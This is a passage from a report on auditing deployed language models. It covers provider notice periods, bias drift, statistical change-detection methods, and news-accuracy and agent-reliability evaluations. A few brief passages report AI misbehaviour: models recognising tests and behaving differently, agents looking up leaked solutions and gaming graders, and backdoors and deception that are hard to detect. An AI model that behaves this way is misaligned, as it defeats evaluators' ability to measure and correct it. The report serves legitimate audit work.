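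A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and concludes that similar scores mean the developers are losing ground. That conclusion may be too strong, since signs of awareness do not show how much that awareness affected a score. Still, the reported increase is a good reason not to treat two equal scores, months apart, as proof that nothing has changed.

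### How much notice providers give

A deployer could repeat its audit in time if providers always announced changes well in advance. Facchini checked whether they do by analysing 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models.

| Firm | Notice it promises before retiring a model | What happened to a model in the study |
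|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | gpt-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | mistral-large-2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: a removal date only |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | gemini-2.0-flash: about 3.5 months |

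For generally available models, the promised periods range from none to six months. Facchini could compare the promised period with the actual one for two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave three months instead of the six in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. All of these periods are well short of the year for which an employer in New York City may rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool.

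Providers can also easily withdraw these promises, which appear in online documentation that they can edit at any time. Every contract Facchini read lets the provider change or discontinue the service. Unhappy customers can leave, but they have no right to a stable model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which the analysis would miss because it covers only public documents.

Providers give even less warning of version drift. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Four of the six firms offer pinned identifiers. Only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind a pinned identifier will stay the same, but this promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Pinned identifiers are still worth using because they protect against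 some replacements, but they can't guarantee constant behaviour.

One person coded the 43 passages with help from a language model, so it is not known whether a second reader would have classified them the same way. The notice periods are easy to check because Facchini lists the source of each.

### Does a stable bias need a new audit?

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the baseline pitch, across five providers and 13 months. In the last wave it held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and business, and all three exceptions came from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. One might conclude that a second audit isn't worth paying for because it would find the same thing. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this view. They studied 18 biases in managerial decisions and found GPT-3.5's responses largely consistent between an early and a late version.

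Facchini accepts that the bias persists but argues that the evidence still expires. The explanation, which Facchini calls a theory of evidence anchoring, depends on two questions. The first is whether the property belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models, for example because providers train them on similar data. The second is whether the organisation accountable for the system also controls when the model changes. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has that control and so knows when its audit result has expired, whereas a company that rents a model from a provider lacks that control. If the renting company relies on an audit of one model to account for a bias that all such models share, the bias will outlast the model and the audit will describe a model no longer in use.

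The direction of the premium stayed the same, as the objection says, but its size and location changed, and those often decide whether a system passes. Half of the founders in the test had an elite education, so the overall funding rates and the gaps imply that DeepSeek's 2025 model funded about 62 per cent of elite founders and 56 per cent of the others, while its successor funded about 91 and 57 per cent. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, falls from 0.89 to 0.63. A common American rule of thumb treats anything under 0.8 as a warning sign, so the first model would pass and the second would fail, even though both are biased in the same direction.

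Some biases may not even keep their direction. The advantage of French names in gpt-4.1 had disappeared after a year, at least at call level. An organisation can show that a particular bias is stable only by repeating the test, and it would have to do so before relying on that stability.

The theory needs more testing. Facchini developed it after collecting the first two waves of data, so those data fit the theory but can't confirm it. The prediction that the premium would appear for every model and every business was made before the last wave of data, but strictly speaking it failed, because of the three exceptions. The study also covers only one kind of decision, and only cases where a provider controls the model and the bias belongs to the class.

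Facchini proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence remains useful after a model is replaced. Alternatively, providers could be required to give notice of changes, keep pinned versions stable and state in every response which model produced it. The first remedy would support a claim such as "models of this kind tend to favour elite founders", but a fund could not use it to determine how strongly its present model does so. The second would help with that, provided the name in the response distinguishes one version from another. The name was not enough for Claude Fable 5.1, because it stayed the same in the records while the premium rose.

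## How auditors detect that a system has changed

An auditor can test whether an audit result still holds by checking for any change in the model, or for a change in one particular behaviour, such as how often the benefits chatbot's answers agree with the policy manual. Checking for any change at all takes much less work, because nobody has to judge whether the answers are good. An auditor can therefore run that check every hour and test the particular behaviour only when the hourly check raises an alarm.

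### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token it knows a probability, and then picks one. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers to detect changes, in four steps:

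1. The auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for a single token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. The auditor repeats the request several times, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic.
3. Later, the auditor collects a second set of replies in the same way.
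4. For each token, the auditor averages the log probabilities in each set and takes the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. The mean of these differences over all tokens is the test statistic.

In symbols, with $n$ tokens and averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ for token $i$, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

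Suppose the replies contain only two tokens. The average log-probability of one moves from −1.20 to −1.35, a fall in probability from about 30 to 26 per cent, and that of the other moves from −1.97 to −1.90. Then $S$, the mean size of the two changes, is 0.11. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor uses a permutation test, which mixes the old and new replies, splits them at random into two sets and calculates $S$ again, many times over. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the auditor concludes that something has changed.

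Most changes to a model, such as further training, alter nearly all its parameters and so affect its answers to everything. Auditors can therefore learn something about a model's answers on food assistance from its reply to "x". Longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some versions further, on as little as one conversation, and deleted parameters from others or added random noise. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint (one model as served by one provider) at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions reached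 0.878 and would cost $332. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking has a clearer advantage in cost than in accuracy.

The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, two providers did not reply and two said they could not share details. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Providers can still change how they serve these models, even though users might expect them to be the most stable.

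The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, lists interfaces from OpenAI and Google that document the option, though some models behind them may not support it. Providers can also make the check harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface. A dishonest provider could recognise the prompt "x" and keep sending the old reply.

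The method is also weak at detecting LoRA, a form of further training that uses fewer computing resources and changes the parameters much less. It can miss faults that affect few requests. Anthropic's routing fault, for example, affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first. If each request had independently had that chance of being affected, an auditor sending one request an hour would have encountered the fault on only about one day in six.

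### Detecting a change from the text alone

When a provider returns no log probabilities, the auditor has to work from the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples. One contains answers from the reference model, which can be the same endpoint at an earlier date, and the other contains answers from the endpoint today. Their test measures how far the answers overlap, position by position:

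$$\text{distance} = \text{overlap}_{\text{old, old}} + \text{overlap}_{\text{new, new}} - 2 \times \text{overlap}_{\text{old, new}}$$

For example, suppose that two old answers to the same prompt have the same token in 30 per cent of positions on average, as do two new answers, but an old and a new answer match in only 24 per cent. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If the system had not changed, the distance would differ from zero only by chance, which the auditor can again assess by shuffling the answers.

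With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect two kinds of alteration, quantisation (storing parameters less precisely to save computing costs) and a hidden watermark in the text. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the model Meta had published. Those models are now old, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test to show that "GPT-5" from one unofficial reseller answered differently from OpenAI's own GPT-5 on two sets of questions.

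At a dollar per check, checking a model once a year costs little, but checking it every hour is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that reduces this cost by using "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability.

Border inputs, where two tokens are tied or nearly tied, can reveal tiny changes to a model when its temperature is low. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of token. If only two tokens are in contention and one's raw score exceeds the other's by $\delta$, the model picks the leading token with probability $1/(1+e^{-\delta/T})$ at temperature $T$. An exact tie gives each token 50 per cent. If a tiny change to the model moves the difference from 0 to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises only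 to 50.25 per cent, which an auditor could hardly notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995 per cent, so a prompt that used to give two different replies now almost always gives one. An ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, would give the same reply at that temperature before and after the change.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one reply. The auditor then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to record the usual mix of replies, and sends each one three times at every later check. In theory, a reply that appears in only the original sample or only the later one is enough to show a change. But three replies are too few to rely on this, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues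 therefore averaged the differences over the five prompts, and when monitoring real endpoints they also required a shift to last at least four days.

The table compares the methods at GPT-4.1 prices. The first three rows come from the study of log probabilities, which used five models, and the others come from the later study of B3IT, which used nine. Small differences in AUC between the two groups therefore mean little.

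| Method | What the auditor reads | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| Model equality testing, random answers | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | $146 | 0.670 |
| Algebra questions | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | $332 | 0.878 |
| B3IT | First token of replies to 5 border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |
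| Model equality testing, temperature 0, cheap version | Answers | $2.20 | 0.61 |
| Model equality testing, temperature 0, best version | Answers | $67 | 0.88 |

B3IT is therefore nearly as accurate as log-probability tracking, and it works on more endpoints. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints, but they chose cheap endpoints, so the figure may differ for the most expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

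After a change, an auditor may have to search for new border inputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which avoids this search by sending every endpoint the same prompts. Each check takes 800 short requests, compared with 15 for B3IT. In trials, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and quantisation at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

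### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

All these methods involve repeated testing, so the risk of a false alarm grows over time, just as it does with many comparisons in a single audit. Suppose an auditor tests a model every month at the usual false-positive rate of 5 per cent, and the model never changes. The chance that 12 independent tests produce no false alarms is $0.95^{12}$, or 54 per cent, which leaves a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With hourly tests, the auditor should expect about 438 false alarms a year. For this reason, Chauvin and colleagues, who ran hourly checks for four months, reported a change only when the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

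The problem also arises when an auditor keeps adding data to one test and checks the p-value each time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who does this for long enough is certain to get a "significant" result eventually. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on two simulated datasets in which nothing changed. An ordinary test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs on one dataset and 67 per cent on the other.

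A simple way to limit false positives across multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. For 12 monthly tests, the significance threshold for each would fall from 5 per cent to 0.42 per cent. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use the correction in *You've Changed* when they compare many features of a model's writing, such as its emotional tone and the variety of its vocabulary. However, the auditor has to decide on the number of tests in advance, and stricter tests miss more real changes.

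### Tests that allow the auditor to look at any time

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the auditor checks the data or when they stop. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the system has not changed. On Li's data, one such test raised a false alarm in only 3 per cent of runs.

An auditor can check the benefits chatbot with the simplest version that Zhou and colleagues describe. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that 70 per cent of the chatbot's answers are correct, against the claim that at least 90 per cent are. A wrong answer has a probability of 30 per cent if the auditor is right and 10 per cent if the chatbot just meets the claimed 90 per cent, so each wrong answer multiplies the money by 3. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

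If the chatbot's accuracy is 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1. The bet is fair, so the auditor can't expect to make money. If accuracy is 70 per cent, the money typically grows by about 17 per cent per question and passes $20 after about 20 questions.

The auditor rejects the claim when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is $20. Somebody who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, because otherwise players who stopped at $20 would finish with more than $1 on average. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that this limit holds however long the game lasts, so the auditor can check the total after every answer for years.

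However, the money can run down while the system is working well. Suppose the chatbot answers 100 questions at 97 per cent accuracy and then falls to 70 per cent. The auditor would have almost nothing left by then, and would typically need about 157 more questions to reach $20, instead of 20 questions. Starting again with a fresh dollar every month would shorten the delay, but each new game would carry its own 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues also describe versions that search for the moment of change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring in general as a problem of controlling false alarms while keeping the delay short.

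### Testing for a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to test whether one chosen behaviour has changed. Their test has these parts:

- **The behaviour score.** The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and the new model and gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
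- **The tolerance.** The auditor decides how large a difference between the two sets of scores is acceptable, and calls it $\epsilon$. Setting it to zero means that any difference counts.
- **The wealth process.** Wealth starts at 1. After each batch of prompts, the auditor multiplies it by a number that tends to exceed 1 if the scores differ by more than the tolerance.
- **The decision.** The auditor reports a change when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

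For a batch of $b$ prompts, with old scores $s_i$ and new scores $s'_i$, the multiplier is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1+\phi(s_i)-\phi(s'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network trained on earlier batches to tell old scores from new ones. The bet is fixed before the current batch is used, which keeps it fair. If the two models behave alike, $\phi(s_i)$ and $\phi(s'_i)$ are equal on average and wealth does not tend to grow. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ makes the bet slightly unfavourable, so that wealth does not tend to grow from differences within the tolerance either.

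At $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is again 20. If wealth grows 1.35-fold per batch, it reaches 20.1 after ten batches, or 1,000 prompts at 100 per batch. Smaller changes take longer to detect because wealth grows more slowly. At 1.1-fold growth per batch, the auditor needs 32 batches.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they had trained to lose their safety behaviour. With $\epsilon = 0$ and up to 2,000 prompts, it detected the change in almost 80 per cent of cases, even for the altered versions closest to the original. When they compared a model with itself, false positives stayed below 5 per cent. These results date from 2024–25, and today's commercial models are very different, so the detection rate might not be the same for them. The guarantee against false alarms is mathematical and doesn't depend on the model.

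Choosing the tolerance takes some judgement. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and checked whether it had become more toxic. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.0038, the difference that changing only the sampling settings had produced, and the test detected all five retrained models. It detected fewer at higher tolerances. An agency could likewise measure how much its chatbot's scores vary between two harmless configurations and set the tolerance just above that.

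The test also needs answers from the old model, which the provider may have retired, so an auditor should save a large stock of answers on the day of the audit. The auditor should save the answers, not just their scores, because the scorer may change too. If an AI model does the scoring and its provider updates it, the old and new scores are not comparable. The auditor can then score the saved answers again alongside the new ones.

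Li proposes a method for continuous monitoring, where an AI judge scores new conversations as they arrive and there are no old answers to the same questions to compare them with. The auditor keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already rated and regularly has the judge re-score some of them. Because these answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests where a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, the method used 200 such answers and re-scored one for every five new conversations. It detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and less frequent checks, it detected the replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

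Some behaviours are hard to test this way. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed to find a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Other behaviours, such as deception, are hard to test because nobody has a reliable way to score them.

### What an alarm means

A detected change is not necessarily harmful. In December 2025 the Stability Monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their measure of distance and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks ($R^2 = 0.392$), so a large distance is a poor guide to how much worse a model has become. Behavioural tests can also detect improvements. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a model that translated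 much better, their test detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

An update that improves a system on average can still make some answers worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the new one chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, each update broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that had been correct before. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in probabilities, but none was the best predictor of these failures for every task and update. After an alarm, the benefits agency could therefore ask the chatbot its old test questions again and compare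 the answers one by one, as well as recalculating the average.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that a system is safe either. Log-probability tracking and B3IT examine only the first token of an answer, so they would miss a change that shortens answers without affecting that token. An auditor who tests the model directly will also miss changes to the software around it, as would have happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Zhou and colleagues stress that passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that a system is robust, because the auditor may have tested for the wrong things.

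These tests also can't detect a change in how people use a system. If people start asking the benefits chatbot about rent, which its manual doesn't cover, it may give them wrong advice while its answers to the test prompts stay the same. The agency would notice this only in its own records.

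## Testing how well the system performs

To check whether a system's answers are right, an auditor has to choose questions, collect the answers and have somebody mark them. Public broadcasters have done this twice for questions about the news. The BBC published *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* in February 2025. In October 2025 it published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Both studies tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

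| | February 2025 study | October 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the answers | 5–6 December 2024 | 24 May–10 June 2025 |
| Questions | 100, from trending Google searches | 30 core questions from real search queries, plus optional local ones |
| Languages | English | 14 |
| Product versions | Mostly paid | Free |
| Markers | 45 BBC journalists | 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters |
| Answers marked | 362 | 2,709 to the core questions |
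| Answers with a significant issue | 51% | 45% |

The journalists rated each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, sourcing and context. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. For example, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in May 2025 that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April.

### Choosing the questions

A general-purpose AI system comes with no list of test questions, so an auditor does best to start from what people actually ask. The BBC/EBU team began with real search queries and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. This let 22 organisations use the same questions, but it probably favoured big international stories over local ones.

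The benefits agency in Indiana can draw on its call records. These have gaps too, since people who phone an office may ask different things from people who type into a chatbot, and the auditor should switch to the chatbot's own transcripts once there are enough of them. Suppose the questions fall into three topics, and the agency has estimated how much harm one wrong answer does in each. (These figures are again invented.)

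| Topic | Share of questions | Correct answers | Harm per error | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours and forms | 60% | 98% | 1 | 1% |
| Income and household rules | 30% | 90% | 10 | 33% |
| Eligibility of students and immigrants | 10% | 70% | 20 | 66% |

The system meets the 90 per cent criterion, with an accuracy of 92.8 per cent when each kind of question is weighted by how often people ask it. But two thirds of the harm comes from a tenth of the questions. The harm weights depend on judgement, so the agency should set them before the test, and the auditor should publish the accuracy for each topic as well as any weighted total.

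A random sample of 400 questions would include only about 40 on students and immigrants, giving that topic a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Drawing 133 questions from each topic instead reduces the margin to 8 points, but the auditor then has to weight the topics by their real shares when calculating the overall figure. A sample of this size can still easily miss a rare and dangerous failure, so "Testing for serious harm to users and others" covers such failures separately.

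The news audits are a good example of how much an average depends on what goes into it. Leaving sourcing aside, 9 per cent of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, against 48 per cent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The assistants generally did worst on fast-moving stories. The 45 per cent average also gives each assistant equal weight, whatever its number of users, and without Gemini it would be about 34 per cent. The auditor should therefore report results by domain and language, as well as overall. ("Testing for discrimination" covers how to compare quality between groups of users.)

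### What a score measures

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The most common problem behind the 45 per cent figure was sourcing, such as a missing link or a claim that the cited article did not support. About 31 per cent of answers had a significant sourcing issue and 20 per cent had a significant accuracy issue, so the 45 per cent is not the share of answers that were false.

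The assistants rank differently when only accuracy is counted. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, about twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. But all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18 and 22 per cent of their answers.

Every test question came with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. These choices suited a study of how assistants treat broadcasters' journalism, but they make it a less direct measure of what people get when they simply ask about the news.

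Refusals can also distort an accuracy score. Gemini declined 12 of the 100 questions in the BBC's study, while in the larger study the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113. Both audits marked only the answers given. An assistant that refuses hard questions can look more accurate than one that attempts them, so the auditor should publish the refusal rate next to the accuracy score.

A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. τ-bench tests how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) handle customer service requests, and researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later removed those tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accuracy rose significantly for the models they tested. An auditor can find such errors only by looking at individual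 questions, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs published results for every question, not just totals.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers defining an evaluation's aim, selecting and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that measure advanced AI, does not cover how to build one's own evaluation or interpret the results, and the benefits agency would need help with both.

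### Leaked answers and changed wording

Published test questions can leak into training data, and an agent with internet access can look up a solution during the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and found agents doing this, which it calls "solution contamination". It also found "grader gaming", in which an agent exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reading a sample of full transcripts is a sensible precaution, because the final score does not reveal either problem.

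The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the accuracy on the original wording. If the benefits chatbot got 90 per cent of tasks right as originally worded and 81 per cent when reworded, its score would be 0.9. Models differed widely on this measure. Most handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when a request was rephrased.

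An auditor can test a benefits chatbot cheaply, but should keep the questions in applicants' own words. Applicants write things like "can i still get stamps if my son moved back in", so a test worded like the policy manual would probably overstate how well the chatbot serves them.

### Repeating each task

Average accuracy does not show whether a system gets the same question right every time. To measure that, the auditor asks each question several times and reports the share of questions on which every attempt succeeds. Researchers write this as pass^k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. By contrast, pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Claw-Eval* (2026) interprets a large gap between the two as a sign that a model can do a task sometimes but not consistently.

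If each attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ attempts succeed}) = p^k.$$

With 90 per cent accuracy and five attempts, this gives $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent.

Real results can be very different because some questions are harder than others. Suppose the chatbot always answers the same nine questions in ten correctly and always fails on the tenth, however many times a person asks it. Its average accuracy is still 90 per cent, but it passes all five attempts on 90 per cent of the questions, not 59 per cent. Attempts made close together may also share a temporary fault, for instance if the policy manual fails to load one morning. The auditor should therefore spread the attempts over several days and measure pass^k directly, not calculate it from the average.

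When a question has $n$ attempts and $c$ successes, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. This estimate is poor when $k$ is close to $n$. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2 per cent chance of a good experience. If the true success rate is 80 per cent and the attempts are independent, the chance is $0.8^8$, or about 17 per cent. The formula is right on average, but with ten trials and $k = 8$ it can only return 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 per cent. An auditor needs many more trials than $k$, or many questions to average over.

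Many papers report an AI agent's accuracy from a single run or don't state how many runs they used. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which had agents attempt 500 tasks ten times each, criticises both practices.

Rabanser and colleagues ran the largest comparison here, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files, and ran each task five times. For a task with success rate $\hat p$, their consistency score is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$. It equals 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, and only 0.36 if four succeed. (A system that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the accuracy next to it.)

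Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability measure combined consistency, robustness and how well the agents judged their own chances of success. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. These results are a good reason to measure reliability separately. However, they are weak evidence of how reliable current agents are, because the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, and the researchers tried only two benchmarks with one software set-up for each. Some of the same researchers sent these findings to NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

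How reliable a system needs to be depends on who checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. Nobody checks the benefits chatbot's answers before applicants read them, so it counts as acting alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. It also recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the test and scoring each measure separately, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

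### Who marks the answers

Experts can judge whether an answer is misleading as well as whether it is false, but they are slow and do not always agree. The BBC assigned questions to journalists who knew the subject and in many cases had written the articles that the assistants cited. They saw the answers in random order, without the assistants' names. The BBC also had some answers marked more than once and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when markers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It reports "moderate" agreement, so the 51 per cent depends partly on who did the marking.

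In the larger study, the broadcasters' project teams checked every issue that a journalist had rated as significant. This check can remove false alarms, but it can't find errors that a journalist missed. The markers also worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their content better. Hiding the assistants' names prevents markers from favouring one assistant over another, but not from marking all of them harshly.

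An AI grader, meaning a language model that marks the answers of another system, can mark thousands of answers in an hour. To check one against people, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a sample of answers from every topic and language, with extra answers that are likely to be wrong.
2. Have two experts mark each answer without seeing the AI's mark, and settle their disagreements.
3. Count separately how often the AI grader accepts correct answers and how often it catches wrong ones.
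4. Repeat the check whenever the grader, its instructions or the kind of question changes.

The third step matters because overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose caseworkers mark 200 of the chatbot's answers and find 180 correct and 20 wrong. The AI grader accepts 174 of the correct answers but catches only 12 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the caseworkers on 186 answers, or 93 per cent, which sounds good until one notices that a grader that accepted everything would reach 90 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

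$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.93 - 0.828}{1 - 0.828} \approx 0.59.$$

The AI grader would estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 91 per cent, close to the true 90, because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the chatbot got worse and its true accuracy fell to 80 per cent, the errors would no longer cancel out and the grader's estimate would be about 85. A fall of 10 points would then look like a fall of less than 6. An auditor who compares audits over time therefore needs to know the grader's error rates, and 20 wrong answers are too few to measure them well.

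Rabanser and colleagues used an AI model to judge safety violations and list this as a limitation of their study. For the benefits chatbot, an AI grader could reasonably mark every answer, with caseworkers re-marking a random sample and all answers on the topics where errors do the most harm. Neither the AI grader nor the caseworkers can determine whether applicants would notice an error, which requires a study with human participants ("Testing what people do with the system").

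### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the chatbot's accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent between two audits. If each audit uses fresh questions, the number needed per audit to detect the fall with 80 per cent power, at the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.113)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}770.$$

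The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

Reusing the same questions usually takes far fewer, because the auditor can compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same question and ignore the many that did not change. If 5 per cent of answers go from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by 3 points, and

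$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times [\,0.05 + 0.02 - (0.05-0.02)^2\,]}{(0.05-0.02)^2} \approx 600.$$

The saving from reusing questions depends on how stable the answers are. If old results did not predict new ones at all, about 12 per cent of answers would get worse, 9 per cent would improve, and there would be no saving. Asking each question several times helps because it removes some of the random variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired statistical test to compare the number of successes on each task between two settings. A task that goes from one success in three attempts to two then counts as an improvement, although the agent still doesn't succeed every time.

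### Did the news assistants improve?

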